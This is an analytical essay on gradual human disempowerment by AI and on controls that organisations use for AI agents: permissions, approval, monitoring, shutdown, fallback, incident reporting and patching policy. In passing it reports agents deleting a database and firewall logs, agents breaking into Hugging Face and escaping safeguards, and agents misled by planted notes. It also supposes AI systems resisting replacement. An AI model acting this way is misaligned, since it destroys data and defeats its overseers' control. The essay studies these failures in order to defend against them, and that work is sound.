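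According to the same notes, human control may not be worth keeping. People are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could itself be a grave mistake.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. Every agent in the tax office could follow its instructions while the office as a whole stopped answering to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He regards disempowerment as the default outcome of very advanced AI, even if developers solve alignment, because people will keep handing over power voluntarily. He doubts that humanity would survive disempowerment for long.

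*The Veto Variable* (2026) proposes that an AI system with a correctly specified goal of improving human welfare might still erode people's ability to overrule it, because losing that ability would set the goal back very little. For instance, a hospital agent that aims only at patients' health would treat a doctor's veto as a delay if the doctor is usually wrong.

Critics can answer that a goal which ignores people's wish to stay in charge was never correctly specified. Much of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Gradual disempowerment seems to require a failure of alignment if an aligned AI is one that protects its users' long-term interests, including their influence, but not if it is only one that does what its user asks today.

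The critical notes also describe a version of the story that their writer finds more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, who come to prefer products that flatter them and play down distant risks. The AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully truthful. People who insist on honest advice become a minority and gradually lose ground to everyone else.

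### Whether a few people would keep power

The critical notes point out that if wages disappeared, income would still go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. Officials and the heads of AI companies would also keep their formal powers. The more likely result is therefore an oligarchy. At least one expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues similarly worried that people will delegate key decisions to tools from the top two AI companies and so hand influence to those companies' owners.

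In reply, Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology changes fast. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so the comparison shows that today's owners might lose power, not that AI systems would replace them.

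This seems to be the strongest objection to the claim that all of humanity could permanently lose influence, but it offers little comfort to people outside the ruling group. A taxpayer whose appeal no person will ever read is in much the same position whether an oligarch or nobody controls the system. The difference matters more for the remedy, because a small ruling group has identifiable members, interests and rivals, and opponents can put pressure on it.

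### Whether people would reverse it in time

According to the same notes, society can wait because a slow problem becomes easier to understand as it unfolds, and people will later have powerful AI to help them solve it. Only a few countries and companies lead the field, so they should be able to agree on limits.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for counting only the feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios society moves towards disaster with hardly any opposition, which Jedlička thinks is implausible because people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. He expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict rather than a calm correction, and that this conflict might stop delegation, reverse it or change it in unexpected ways.

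Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance is hard because the pressure comes from several directions at once. A government that protects jobs will face lobbying from AI companies and competition from countries that don't protect them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that, in a world with AI far beyond today's, each decision made without people will leave them less able to contest the next one, until they have votes but no real power.

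Jedlička is right that the scenarios leave out resistance, which is an important force, but its timing matters as much as its strength. If the tax office's 20,000 staff had gone on strike at step 1, before agents took over their work, they could have stopped the collection of taxes. By step 6, a strike would barely delay a refund. As the problem develops, people understand it better but have less leverage, so if they wait for clear evidence, their resistance could come too late to work.

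### Which premises have evidence

| Premise | Evidence so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Historical, such as oil states; none specific to AI | People without paid work keep their rights and services for decades in highly automated countries |
| AI removes the need | A prediction | Workers' share of income stays near 60% after AI can do most office work |
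| Competition rewards delegation | Partial, from 2025 and 2026 | Organisations that keep human decisions do as well as rivals that drop them |
| Lost influence spreads between domains | Historical, such as tobacco lobbying; a prediction for AI | Governments tax and regulate AI companies effectively even as those companies grow richer |
| Delegation becomes irreversible | A prediction | Heavily automated organisations take work back at a tolerable cost |

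The recent evidence for the third premise is mixed. At the software company that set its engineers a target for AI-assisted output, people came to review a smaller share of code changes. Most firms in the Bank of England's survey had deployed agents, but very few let them act with little human involvement. Neither case shows that competition is why firms adopt agents, since a firm with no rivals might adopt them simply because they are useful.

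*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, suggests an early form of the problem. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win business while their work drifts away from what people value, the third premise would gain support long before AI replaced anyone entirely. This link to Kulveit's scenario is an argument; the study did not observe it.

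Probability estimates for the whole hypothesis are little more than guesses. One of Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10%, or 5% with practical precautions, and cited gradual disempowerment as a reason. That seems high, because the second step of gradual disempowerment, in which human work is no longer needed, has barely begun.

### When reversal becomes hard

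Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation permanently disempowers people only if they also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence, such as the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For an organisation like the tax office, four losses would make delegation hard to reverse.

The new government lacks trained staff. It wants 3,000 inspectors and can train 500 a year, so the programme takes six years, longer than a five-year parliament. Service gets worse before it improves, and the next government could easily cancel the programme halfway through. Once the last experienced inspectors have retired, the office would also have to design the training from scratch.

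**No alternative supplier.** The government might want to keep the agents but put someone else in charge of them. It would then need another company that can do the work, and its own records in a form that company can use. Most financial firms in the Cambridge survey relied on outside models, but that doesn't show how many could switch suppliers.

Somebody needs the legal right to order a change or challenge a decision. The Australian government gave up Robodebt's income averaging when it conceded Deanna Amato's court case. If parliament had made the software's calculation legally final, she would probably have had no case.

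**People may lose the will to reverse the delegation.** Taxpayers like fast refunds, officials don't want the blame for a difficult transition, and the supplier wants to keep its contract. This loss of will is hard to detect because if nobody tries to reverse the delegation, there is no failed attempt to study.

Some of these losses are easier for an organisation to repair than others. A parliament with legal authority and enough determination can pay for training or build its own software. Trained inspectors can't do much if the law forbids them to overrule the agent and no politician wants to change the law. Losing staff is therefore serious but recoverable, while losing both legal authority and political will could leave the other problems unsolved indefinitely.

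Even that isn't permanent, because people once built tax offices from nothing, and a country that had kept its inspectors could train another country's. For delegation to be irreversible everywhere, something would have to keep blocking every attempt to reverse it. Automated police could do this, but whoever commands them would still hold power. AI systems that resist being replaced could also do it, but they would be misaligned. Both cases fit the critics' account at least as well as Kulveit's.

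The remaining possibility is that competition would be so fierce that any country that took decisions back would fall behind and have to reverse course. This would be a separate danger that depends on governments failing to agree on common limits. Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI would work poorly unless most countries adopted them, and write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

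## Measures inside one organisation: permissions, monitoring, shutdown and manual fallback

A single bank or hospital can decide which agents to use, if any, what they can access and which actions need a person's approval, even though it can't stop countries from competing to delegate to agents. Once an agent is running, staff have to notice its mistakes, stop it, repair the damage and keep the service going in the meantime.

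These measures change different parts of the harm formula. Permissions limit r, the harm per unit of time while a failure continues, and requiring approval can prevent a wrong action. Monitoring shortens detection, a shutdown procedure shortens containment, and backups shorten recovery. A manual fallback is a tested way to keep a service running without the agent. It lowers k, the harm that degraded service does until everything is back to normal.

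The bank's fraud agent is a convenient test case. Suppose the bank's monitoring software flags 1,200 payments a day, or 50 an hour around the clock, and 60 of them are fraudulent, at £2,000 each. The agent holds 200 payments, including 50 of the frauds, and lets 1,000 through, including the other ten. A trained analyst needs 12 minutes to review a payment properly. (All these figures are invented.)

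### Whether to use an agent, and for what

Stix and colleagues, who proposed the three degrees of loss of control, also devised a framework for limiting the danger from an AI system through its deployment context, affordances and permissions, all of which lie outside the model. Researchers don't agree on which abilities or tendencies would lead to a loss of control, or at what level, but an organisation can act on these three factors without waiting for an answer.

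The deployment context is the combination of an environment and a use case. An AI system that transcribes an army's old documents is much less dangerous than one that helps it select targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would have severe effects and could easily escalate because the surroundings are complex or the time to respond is short. They list critical infrastructure, armed forces and AI research among the environments where this is likely. Whatever the context, they want organisations to work out which connected systems a malfunction could bring down. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits.

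The fraud agent works in a high-stakes environment, but its use case is fairly modest because a wrong hold affects one customer and staff can release the payment. The bank still has to check what other software does when a payment is held. If it immediately blocks the customer's cards, a small mistake could leave her stranded at a petrol station.

An organisation may also not need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping those that have little value. The only drawback is losing the agent's benefits, which can be large if the people who now do the work make many mistakes.

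### Affordances, permissions and least privilege

An AI system's affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. In an example from Stix and colleagues, access to a social media site is an affordance, but the system may have permission only to read posts, not to publish them. They recommend asking whether the task requires each affordance and what harm could result from each action it allows.

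For permissions they rely on least privilege, an old computer security principle that gives each user or program only the access its task requires. The fraud agent should be able to read the payment history only of customers whose payments the software has flagged, and to hold only flagged payments. If a fault then made it hold every payment it could, it would hold 50 an hour, whereas it might hold thousands if it had permission to hold any payment at the bank.

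Permissions can also limit volume. The agent normally holds about eight payments an hour, so the bank could have ordinary software withdraw its permission after 30 holds within an hour. An agent that held every flagged payment would reach that limit in 36 minutes. An agent working correctly might also reach it during a real wave of fraud, and the bank would then lose the agent when it was most useful.

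The cyber agencies also recommend that credentials expire when a job is complete, and that software check permissions at each request instead of once at start-up. At PocketOS, the car-rental software company, nobody had meant to give the agent the token it used to delete the database, so a list of what the company had deliberately granted would not have included it. An organisation therefore also has to search the files its agents can read for stray passwords and tokens.

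Least privilege takes little computing power, but it tries staff's patience because every new task needs a new grant. Staff who tire of asking tend to give the agent broad access once and forget about it. Stix and colleagues advise organisations to reassess everything at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. They acknowledge that tight limits make a system less useful, and they expect economic and strategic pressure to erode those limits over time. Future systems might also persuade poorly informed users to grant more access.

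The paper doesn't test the framework, which was written for catastrophic losses of control, not everyday errors. It probably suits everyday errors at least as well. An agent with no means of deleting a database can't delete it, whether it misunderstands a task, is manipulated by an attacker or pursues a goal of its own. Least privilege can't help when the agent misuses access it needs, for example by holding the wrong customer's payment.

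### What the five countries' cyber agencies advise

The guidance that agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand published on 1 May 2026 is the most detailed official advice for organisations that use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five classes:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs, or from someone else using its identity. In the agencies' example, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems and contracts, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool connected to it can approve payments.
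- Design and configuration risks come from how the organisation sets the agent up. A customer-support agent might rely on an authorisation that the software checked only at start-up, or share a poorly separated environment with the agents that handle refunds.
- Behaviour risks arise when the agent meets its goal in a way nobody wanted, misleads people, or follows a harmful instruction. The agent that deleted the firewall logs belongs here.
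- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside suppliers. A small planning fault can make agents pass a task back and forth until the system is overloaded, and one agent may accept another's invented output as true.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish why something happened. If several agents each handled part of a payment, with separate logs, investigators may not find the step that went wrong.

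The classes describe causes, so an incident in any of them could be trivial or disastrous. They make a useful checklist for people who would otherwise think only about attackers. The agencies also recommend the control-loop analysis that Barrett and colleagues applied to AI.

The agencies mainly advise organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to extend an agent's access and independence in stages, with an evaluation before each step and the option of going back. They also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This partly conflicts with the staged approach, since an agent that keeps gaining access will presumably reach something sensitive. The stricter advice seems to apply until security methods and standards mature. Until then, the agencies want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment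 over efficiency gains".

The bank could make the fraud agent's holds reversible by having each one expire after 24 hours unless an analyst confirms it. A wrong hold would then end even if nobody noticed it. But the bank would need enough analysts to confirm the correct holds in time, or the frauds would go through a day late. Railway's 48-hour delay before deleting customers' data also allows mistakes to be undone, and requires only some storage.

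The guidance lists more than 100 practices, from encrypted identities for agents to staff training. Its main weakness is that it doesn't rank them by how much harm each would prevent. A large bank can probably implement them all, but a small hospital will have to choose which ones to adopt without that ranking.

### Approval of irreversible actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where an error would do serious damage or be hard to reverse, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They say that the people who design or operate the system, and never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A person should approve every request to delete logs before it is carried out.

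Some banks already require human approval for work done by AI agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, citing a June 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report, describes an agent at the American bank BNY that finds security flaws and writes code to fix them, then asks a human manager for approval. The law firm Phelps Dunbar, in *Agentic AI* (2025), advises community banks to require human sign-off before they file suspicious activity reports drafted by an agent.

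The fraud agent shows why permissions should depend more on whether an action can be reversed than on how important it is. The agent should be able to hold a payment without asking, because the money is gone if it doesn't act within seconds, and an analyst can release the payment later. It should need approval to release a held payment, because the bank may never get the money back. A hospital could similarly require approval for an agent to change a dose, but not to raise an alarm about a patient, which shouldn't be delayed.

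Suppose the agent, after further checks, recommends releasing 150 of the 200 payments held each day, and three of those recommendations are wrong. Analysts who spend 12 minutes on each payment, or 30 hours a day in total, might catch 80% of the errors, or 2.4 a day. If the bank assigns one person for two and a half hours, that person has a minute for each payment and might catch 10% of the errors, or 0.3 a day. The bank would then lose almost as much as it would if nobody had to approve the releases.

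A reviewer checking an agent's payments needs experience investigating fraud, and extra time doesn't make up for lacking it. The reviewer also needs the original records and a way to check them without relying on the agent, such as phoning the customer. The agent's summary alone isn't enough even for an expert, because an agent misled by a planted note will describe the payment as normal.

Weak human approval can increase the harm. A manager who believes that a person checks every payment may let the agent handle larger ones. When a bad payment gets through, the blame tends to fall on the reviewer who approved it, even though the bank gave that person only a minute to decide.

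The agencies suggest having other agents approve actions of moderate importance, and also requiring a human's approval for the most serious ones. This saves staff time. But Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that capable models tend to make similar mistakes, so agreement among three agents is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviewers.

### Monitoring

Approval covers only the actions somebody thought to list, so monitoring has to catch the rest, and only after they have happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls, internal steps and permission changes, with automatic alerts for unusual patterns. The agent should not be able to write to its own logs.

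A sudden change is fairly easy to detect automatically, for example with the limit of 30 holds an hour. A fault that makes the agent miss more fraud is harder to find because a missed fraud looks like an ordinary payment. The bank could have analysts recheck a random 50 of the 1,000 payments the agent lets through each day. If the agent normally misses ten frauds a day, the analysts would find one about every two days. If a fault raised that number to 30, they would find about three every two days and would probably notice within a week or so. With a sample of ten a day, they would need five weeks to collect the same evidence.

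The extra fraud costs £40,000 a day, so a week's delay costs £280,000 and five weeks' delay costs £1.4 million. The larger sample takes ten hours of analysts' time a day, and the smaller one takes two. Sampling also has to continue through years when it finds nothing unusual, and a manager looking for savings may well cut it.

Monitoring designed for ordinary software can miss what agents do. In May the US standards agency NIST held a workshop with more than 400 people. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that tools which watch networks, devices and logins may not detect a prompt injection, a change in a model's behaviour or an unauthorised action by an agent.

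One answer is to use AI to monitor AI. On 16 October, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, the agencies recommend using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, that can check each other. Using different families should reduce shared mistakes but not eliminate them. The agencies also recommend placing decoys where an agent has no reason to go, so that contact with one raises an alarm, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Decoys produce few false alarms, but they can't reveal an agent that does damage within its permitted area.

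Someone must also have the job of responding to the alerts, or they will go unread, as Knight Capital's warning emails did.

### Shutdown

Switching off an agent sounds like pressing a button, but an agent may be logged in to a dozen services and may have started other programs. Participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that isolating one machine might not stop it, as ExecutiveGov reports. The October practices also call for ways to block or terminate agents quickly. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the US agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but that organisations which use agents can apply them too. For the fraud agent, a shutdown procedure based on this advice would have five steps:

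1. Stop the agent's current tasks and accept no new ones.
2. Cancel its credentials for the payment system, the customer records and every other service.
3. Find and stop any programs or helper agents that it started.
4. Preserve the logs and the state of the system for investigators.
5. Send newly flagged payments to the manual fallback.

According to The Vanguard USA, the recommended practices include a policy for shutting an agent down when it misbehaves, when its monitor fails or when someone tampers with the monitor. This is sensible, because a bank that can't see what its agent is doing can't know whether to keep the agent running. But under such a policy, a fault in the monitoring software can interrupt a healthy service.

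Shutting down an agent can do serious harm. With the fraud agent off, 50 flagged payments still arrive every hour. If the bank makes them wait, about 1,140 honest customers a day can't pay their rent or their suppliers. If it lets them all through, fraud losses rise from £20,000 to £120,000 a day. In a hospital where an agent forwards urgent test results to doctors, a shutdown could leave them unaware of a dangerous result until someone in the laboratory phones them.

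People who know this will hesitate, so containment will take longer. They need to know beforehand who can order a shutdown outside working hours and what will replace the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default, and that a system keep some of its functions when others fail. For example, the bank could withdraw the fraud agent's permission to hold payments but let it continue to recommend holds to analysts. This would suit an ordinary fault, but it would be a poor choice if an attacker might be controlling the agent, because the agent could still read customers' records and give the analysts bad advice.

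PocketOS's database was gone in nine seconds, too quickly for any shutdown procedure to have saved it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a similar warning from the workshop, that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. An automatic switch can stop a fault that takes half an hour to do its damage, but when the damage takes seconds, an organisation has to rely on permissions and approval beforehand and on backups afterwards.

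### Restoring data and restarting the agent

A backup shortens recovery only if it survives the failure. The organisation should therefore keep at least one copy that the agent's credentials can't change or delete, and should regularly test restoring from it.

Slow detection can also make a good backup useless. If the bank keeps copies for 30 days and its agent has been altering customer records by mistake for 92 days, every copy contains errors. Even a clean copy from before the fault would lack three months of genuine changes, which staff would have to enter again. Keeping copies for longer helps, but a log of each change is often better, because staff can reverse the agent's changes one by one and leave everyone else's alone.

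The agent also needs restoring, and the cyber agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to one that behaved well. If a bank rents its model, the developer may have withdrawn the old version. Clubic reports that, under the October practices, operators should rebuild affected environments from verified copies and look for anything the agent left behind that could let it back in. Before restarting an agent, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism all work, according to The Vanguard USA. These checks lengthen the outage, so managers under pressure to reopen will want to skip them.

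### Manual fallback

Ten analysts who each work eight hours can review 400 flagged payments a day, a third of the total. If they choose payments at random, recognise every fraud they review and let the unchecked payments through, they stop 20 of the 60 frauds. This cuts the loss for each day the agent is off from £120,000 to £80,000.

On that basis a fallback looks like a bad investment. A team that costs £800,000 a year and prevents £40,000 of losses each day the agent is off pays for itself only if the agent is off for at least 20 days a year, and few banks would keep an agent that was off that much. This probably explains why organisations let their fallbacks deteriorate.

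But the team can check the agent's work while it runs. Checking proposed releases takes 30 hours a day and rechecking a sample of 50 takes another ten, which together is half of the team's 80 hours. In an outage, the analysts can drop both jobs and review flagged payments instead, so the staff the bank pays for approval and monitoring also provide much of its fallback. The analysts also stay in practice because they investigate real payments every day. They could do better than the random sample suggests by starting with the largest payments.

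A bank that employs only enough people to approve the agent's recommendations gets none of these benefits. On the worst day of the year, its two or three reviewers are out of practice and have 1,200 payments to review.

A fallback can also fail because the instructions are on the system that has gone down, or because the analysts need a search tool that only the agent can use. A drill reveals such problems with little harm. The bank could switch the agent off for an afternoon every three months and count how many payments the team clears and how many test frauds it catches. Drills slow the service down, so managers like to hold them at quiet times, when the results look better than they would in a real emergency. A short drill is also weak evidence of how the team would cope with an outage that lasts for days.

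The calculation in pounds is less relevant for a hospital or a power grid. If patients could die within an hour of the agent being shut down, the hospital needs enough trained people on every shift to take over, even if the agent never fails. If it can't afford them, it should probably keep the agent out of tasks that can't wait.

### What US banks were doing in November 2026

The best account of recent practice is Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), which appeared on 23 November. It relies on unnamed banking and industry sources. Several large and mid-sized banks set up internal teams after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The teams studied how the models had got past their restrictions and whether the banks had similar weaknesses. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face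 incidents* carries a fuller text of the same report. The number of sources behind each measure varies:

| Measure | What the banks were doing | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Separating agents from critical systems | Four |
| Credentials | Restricting the logins that agents receive and the systems they may use | Two |
| Running time and workload | Limiting how long agents can work and how much they can do | One |
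| Protected records | Keeping passwords and activity records out of agents' reach | One; three say banks tested or extended some existing access controls |
| Shutdown | Reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify the processes it created | Four |
| Manual fallback | Testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One |

These controls match much of the cyber agencies' advice, but the work that banks give their agents matches it less well. According to the Hindustan Times, all the major US banks use agents in areas such as payments and wealth management, which are hard to call non-sensitive. The banks seem to have accepted more risk than the agencies recommend and to be adding controls to compensate. They are stricter with other people's agents, which they had already been blocking from customers' accounts.

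The Reuters report is evidence that banks are adopting controls, but it does not show whether the controls work. No bank had suffered an incident like Hugging Face's before the changes, so a year without one afterwards would prove little. Reviewing a kill switch also does not mean that a bank has one that works. The banks' tests of their backup processes could provide better evidence, such as how many minutes staff need to disconnect an agent and how much of its work they can do by hand, but Reuters gives no results.

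## Measures across organisations, and how the intervention points compare

A bank that tests its own kill switch learns nothing about the agents at other banks or the cloud company they all rent computers from. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures arise between different organisations' agents, where no single organisation's controls apply, and that nobody is yet in a position to act on some of these risks. A regulator, a supplier, an auditor, or a competitor willing to disclose its own problems can help with others.

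### Incident reports and notice to victims

When one organisation reports an incident, others can stop the same fault sooner. Suppose five government agencies start using the faulty benefits agent on the same day, and each loses $100,000 a day to wrong refusals. One agency audits its agent and finds the fault after 30 days, having lost $3 million. The others would take 540 days to find it. If the first agency doesn't tell the others, the five lose $219 million in total. If it warns them and they switch off their agents that day, the total is $15 million.

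A report of a nine-second deletion comes too late to help the first victim, but it might prevent another. Railway's lack of a safeguard against sudden deletion was public knowledge before the PocketOS case, but nobody was required to act on it. A reporting scheme therefore also needs someone with the power to require a fix.

Prompt notice lets victims limit the damage, but reporting deadlines usually start when an organisation discovers the incident. In Anthropic's earliest case, discovery took months and notice followed a few days later, so a 72-hour deadline would have made hardly any difference.

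The most detailed official advice on notice is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary US practices of 16 October. They recommend that operators set up a channel for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour, which could speed up detection as well as notice. National Law Review adds that operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it used those systems only to reach another target, and should share timelines and transcripts with them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. That seems harsh, since the practices do cover notice, but partly fair, since they are voluntary and a victim still depends on the goodwill and logs of the company whose agent broke in.

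The practices also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. Actions that result from a prompt injection count as instructed, so the definition excludes them. It probably also excludes bad decisions that a benefits agent makes within its authority. The definition suits research on agents that overstep by themselves, but statistics based on it would miss a lot of harm. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering separate guidance for malfunctions and misuse, alongside guidance for cyberattacks.

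### Current rules in the EU, the UK and the US

| Rule | Status | Who it covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Applies since 17 January 2025 | Financial firms, and technology suppliers that EU supervisors designate as critical | Firms report major incidents within 24 hours of noticing them; supervisors can inspect critical suppliers |
| EU NIS2 directive | National laws due by 17 October 2024 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 |
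| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Apply since 2 August 2025 | Developers of the most advanced models | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |
| UK NIS Regulations | In force since May 2018 | Essential services and some digital services | Report incidents that significantly affect service within 72 hours |
| UK critical third parties regime | In force since 1 January 2025 | Suppliers to financial firms, once the Treasury designates them | Test resilience and report major incidents |
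| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Still in Parliament in late November 2026 | Would add data centres, IT service companies and critical suppliers | Would require first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 |
| US bank incident rule | In force since 2022 | Banks and companies that run services for them | Banks tell their regulator within 36 hours; suppliers tell affected banks |
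| US directive on security updates | Issued 10 June 2026; deadlines bind from 7 December 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | Deal with the most dangerous flaws within three days |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| US practices for AI control incidents | Published 16 October 2026 | Mainly organisations that train or test capable agents | None; entirely voluntary |

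Data-protection law in the EU and the UK separately requires organisations to tell people about a breach that puts them at high risk. In the US, a 2022 law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the duty depends on a final rule from CISA.

Most of these rules concern breaches and outages. The faulty benefits agent causes neither, so it could refuse valid claims for 540 days without triggering any of the deadlines above. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems would come closest to addressing this case, because they cover decisions on public benefits and require reports of serious incidents, but they don't apply yet.

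The British bill would change the most. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* puts the maximum penalty at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) says the bill would let regulators designate a supplier as critical if its failure would significantly disrupt the economy or daily life. Technology companies would also have wider duties to tell customers about serious incidents. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The bill's AI provisions are the least settled. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, but left further measures to later legislation and consultation (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

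### Supervising and diversifying suppliers

On 20 October 2026 a power problem at a Google data centre in London affected 38 cloud services, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). It disrupted the apps of two competing banks, Revolut and Lloyds, and the video systems that courts use for hearings. Revolut's customers had trouble with card payments across Europe. Anyone who kept accounts at both banks as a precaution might have found that neither app worked.

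One bank has little leverage over a supplier of that size, and it can't see which of its competitors depend on the same building. DORA addresses both problems. It makes financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers, which shows supervisors where firms share a dependency. In November 2025 the supervisors designated the first 19 critical suppliers, including Google Cloud. Nobody can count the failures that supervision prevented, so there isn't much evidence that it works, but an outage eleven months after the designations doesn't show that it is useless either.

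Supplier diversity means spreading organisations across different suppliers so that one fault can't stop them all. If twenty hospitals share the supplier from the earlier example, they all fail together about once every 17 years. If ten of them switch to a second supplier that is equally reliable and fully independent, all twenty fail together only about once in 3,300 years. But either supplier can now fail, so a failure at ten hospitals happens about once every eight years. The switch is worthwhile if the ten unaffected hospitals can take the patients.

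If both suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company, and half of each one's failures start there, all twenty hospitals fail together about once every 33 years, and most of the benefit of having two suppliers is lost. Choosing models from different developers has a similar weakness, since capable models tend to make similar mistakes. Diversity also costs money, because it means managing extra contracts and training staff on two systems. No hospital has much reason to pay for it alone, so each will sensibly choose the best product, and they will all end up with the same one.

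### Fast updates against shared outages

In a staged update, a supplier sends new software to a few customers first, waits to see whether problems appear, and then sends it to the rest. CrowdStrike did not stage its 2024 update. The supplier generally has to organise the stages, because every customer would prefer others to go first.

When the update fixes a security flaw, waiting is dangerous. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those under attack, and the median fix took 43 days, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Publishing a fix can also increase the danger for anyone who hasn't installed it, because attackers study the fix to find the flaw. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google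 report that hackers are using language models to do this.

CISA (2026) responded in June with a directive that requires US civilian agencies to fix the worst software flaws faster and lets them postpone others. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of four criteria, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). The criteria are that the software faces the internet, attackers already exploit the flaw, they can automate the attack, and the attack gives them control of the system. Federal deadlines used to average two to three weeks. At one agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws needed the three-day fix and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. The policy will also reach suppliers that many organisations share, because FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use,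 made matching rules mandatory by 7 December.

The argument against hurrying patches is that organisations skip tests. Yuval Itzchakov, a security specialist, says that companies often put emergency patches into critical infrastructure without extensive testing (TechCentral.ie, *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs*, 2026). Jay Clayton blamed the NSA's November outage on patches for PHP flaws that AI had helped to find, Grantham-Philips and colleagues report. CISA had given civilian agencies until Thursday 29 October to deal with PHP flaws that attackers were exploiting (DiMolfetta, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, 2026). That deadline probably didn't cause the outage, because the NSA isn't a civilian agency and its network failed more than two weeks after the deadline.

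An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Twenty organisations use a product with a newly published flaw. Until it installs the fix, each has a 0.2% chance per day of a break-in that costs $5 million, an expected loss of $10,000 a day. There is a 1% chance that the fix is faulty and crashes every system it reaches. A crash costs each affected organisation $2 million if two are hit, but $6 million if all twenty are, because they can't cover for each other and repair crews are scarce. A trial at two organisations reveals half of all faulty fixes within six hours and the rest within three days.

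| When organisations install the fix | Expected loss at 0.2% a day | Expected loss at 2% a day |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty at once | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Two first, the others after six hours | $0.67 million | $1.07 million |
| Two first, the others after three days | $0.58 million | $5.44 million |
| All twenty after 14 days of testing | $2.8 million | $28 million |

In the third row, for example, 18 organisations each wait three days at $10,000 a day, which costs $540,000. The 1% chance of crashing the two trial organisations adds an expected $40,000.

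With little sign of an attack, the three-day trial is best. Once attackers are busy, the six-hour trial is slightly better than no trial, but above about 2.6% a day the twenty should install the fix at once. Waiting two weeks is the worst choice in both columns. CISA's three-day limit leaves room for a trial of several hours, so speed and staging conflict less than they seem to, if suppliers organise the trial and agencies do postpone the 60%. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the deadline.

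A trial of a few days would not have caught Microsoft's dormant bug. A fix also does not remove an attacker who is already inside, so the directive makes agencies check for one in the most severe cases (ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). Agencies' third option is to disable the vulnerable system or disconnect it from the internet (Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). This stops the exposure without a risky update, but only an organisation with a working manual fallback can easily do without the system.

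### Outside audit

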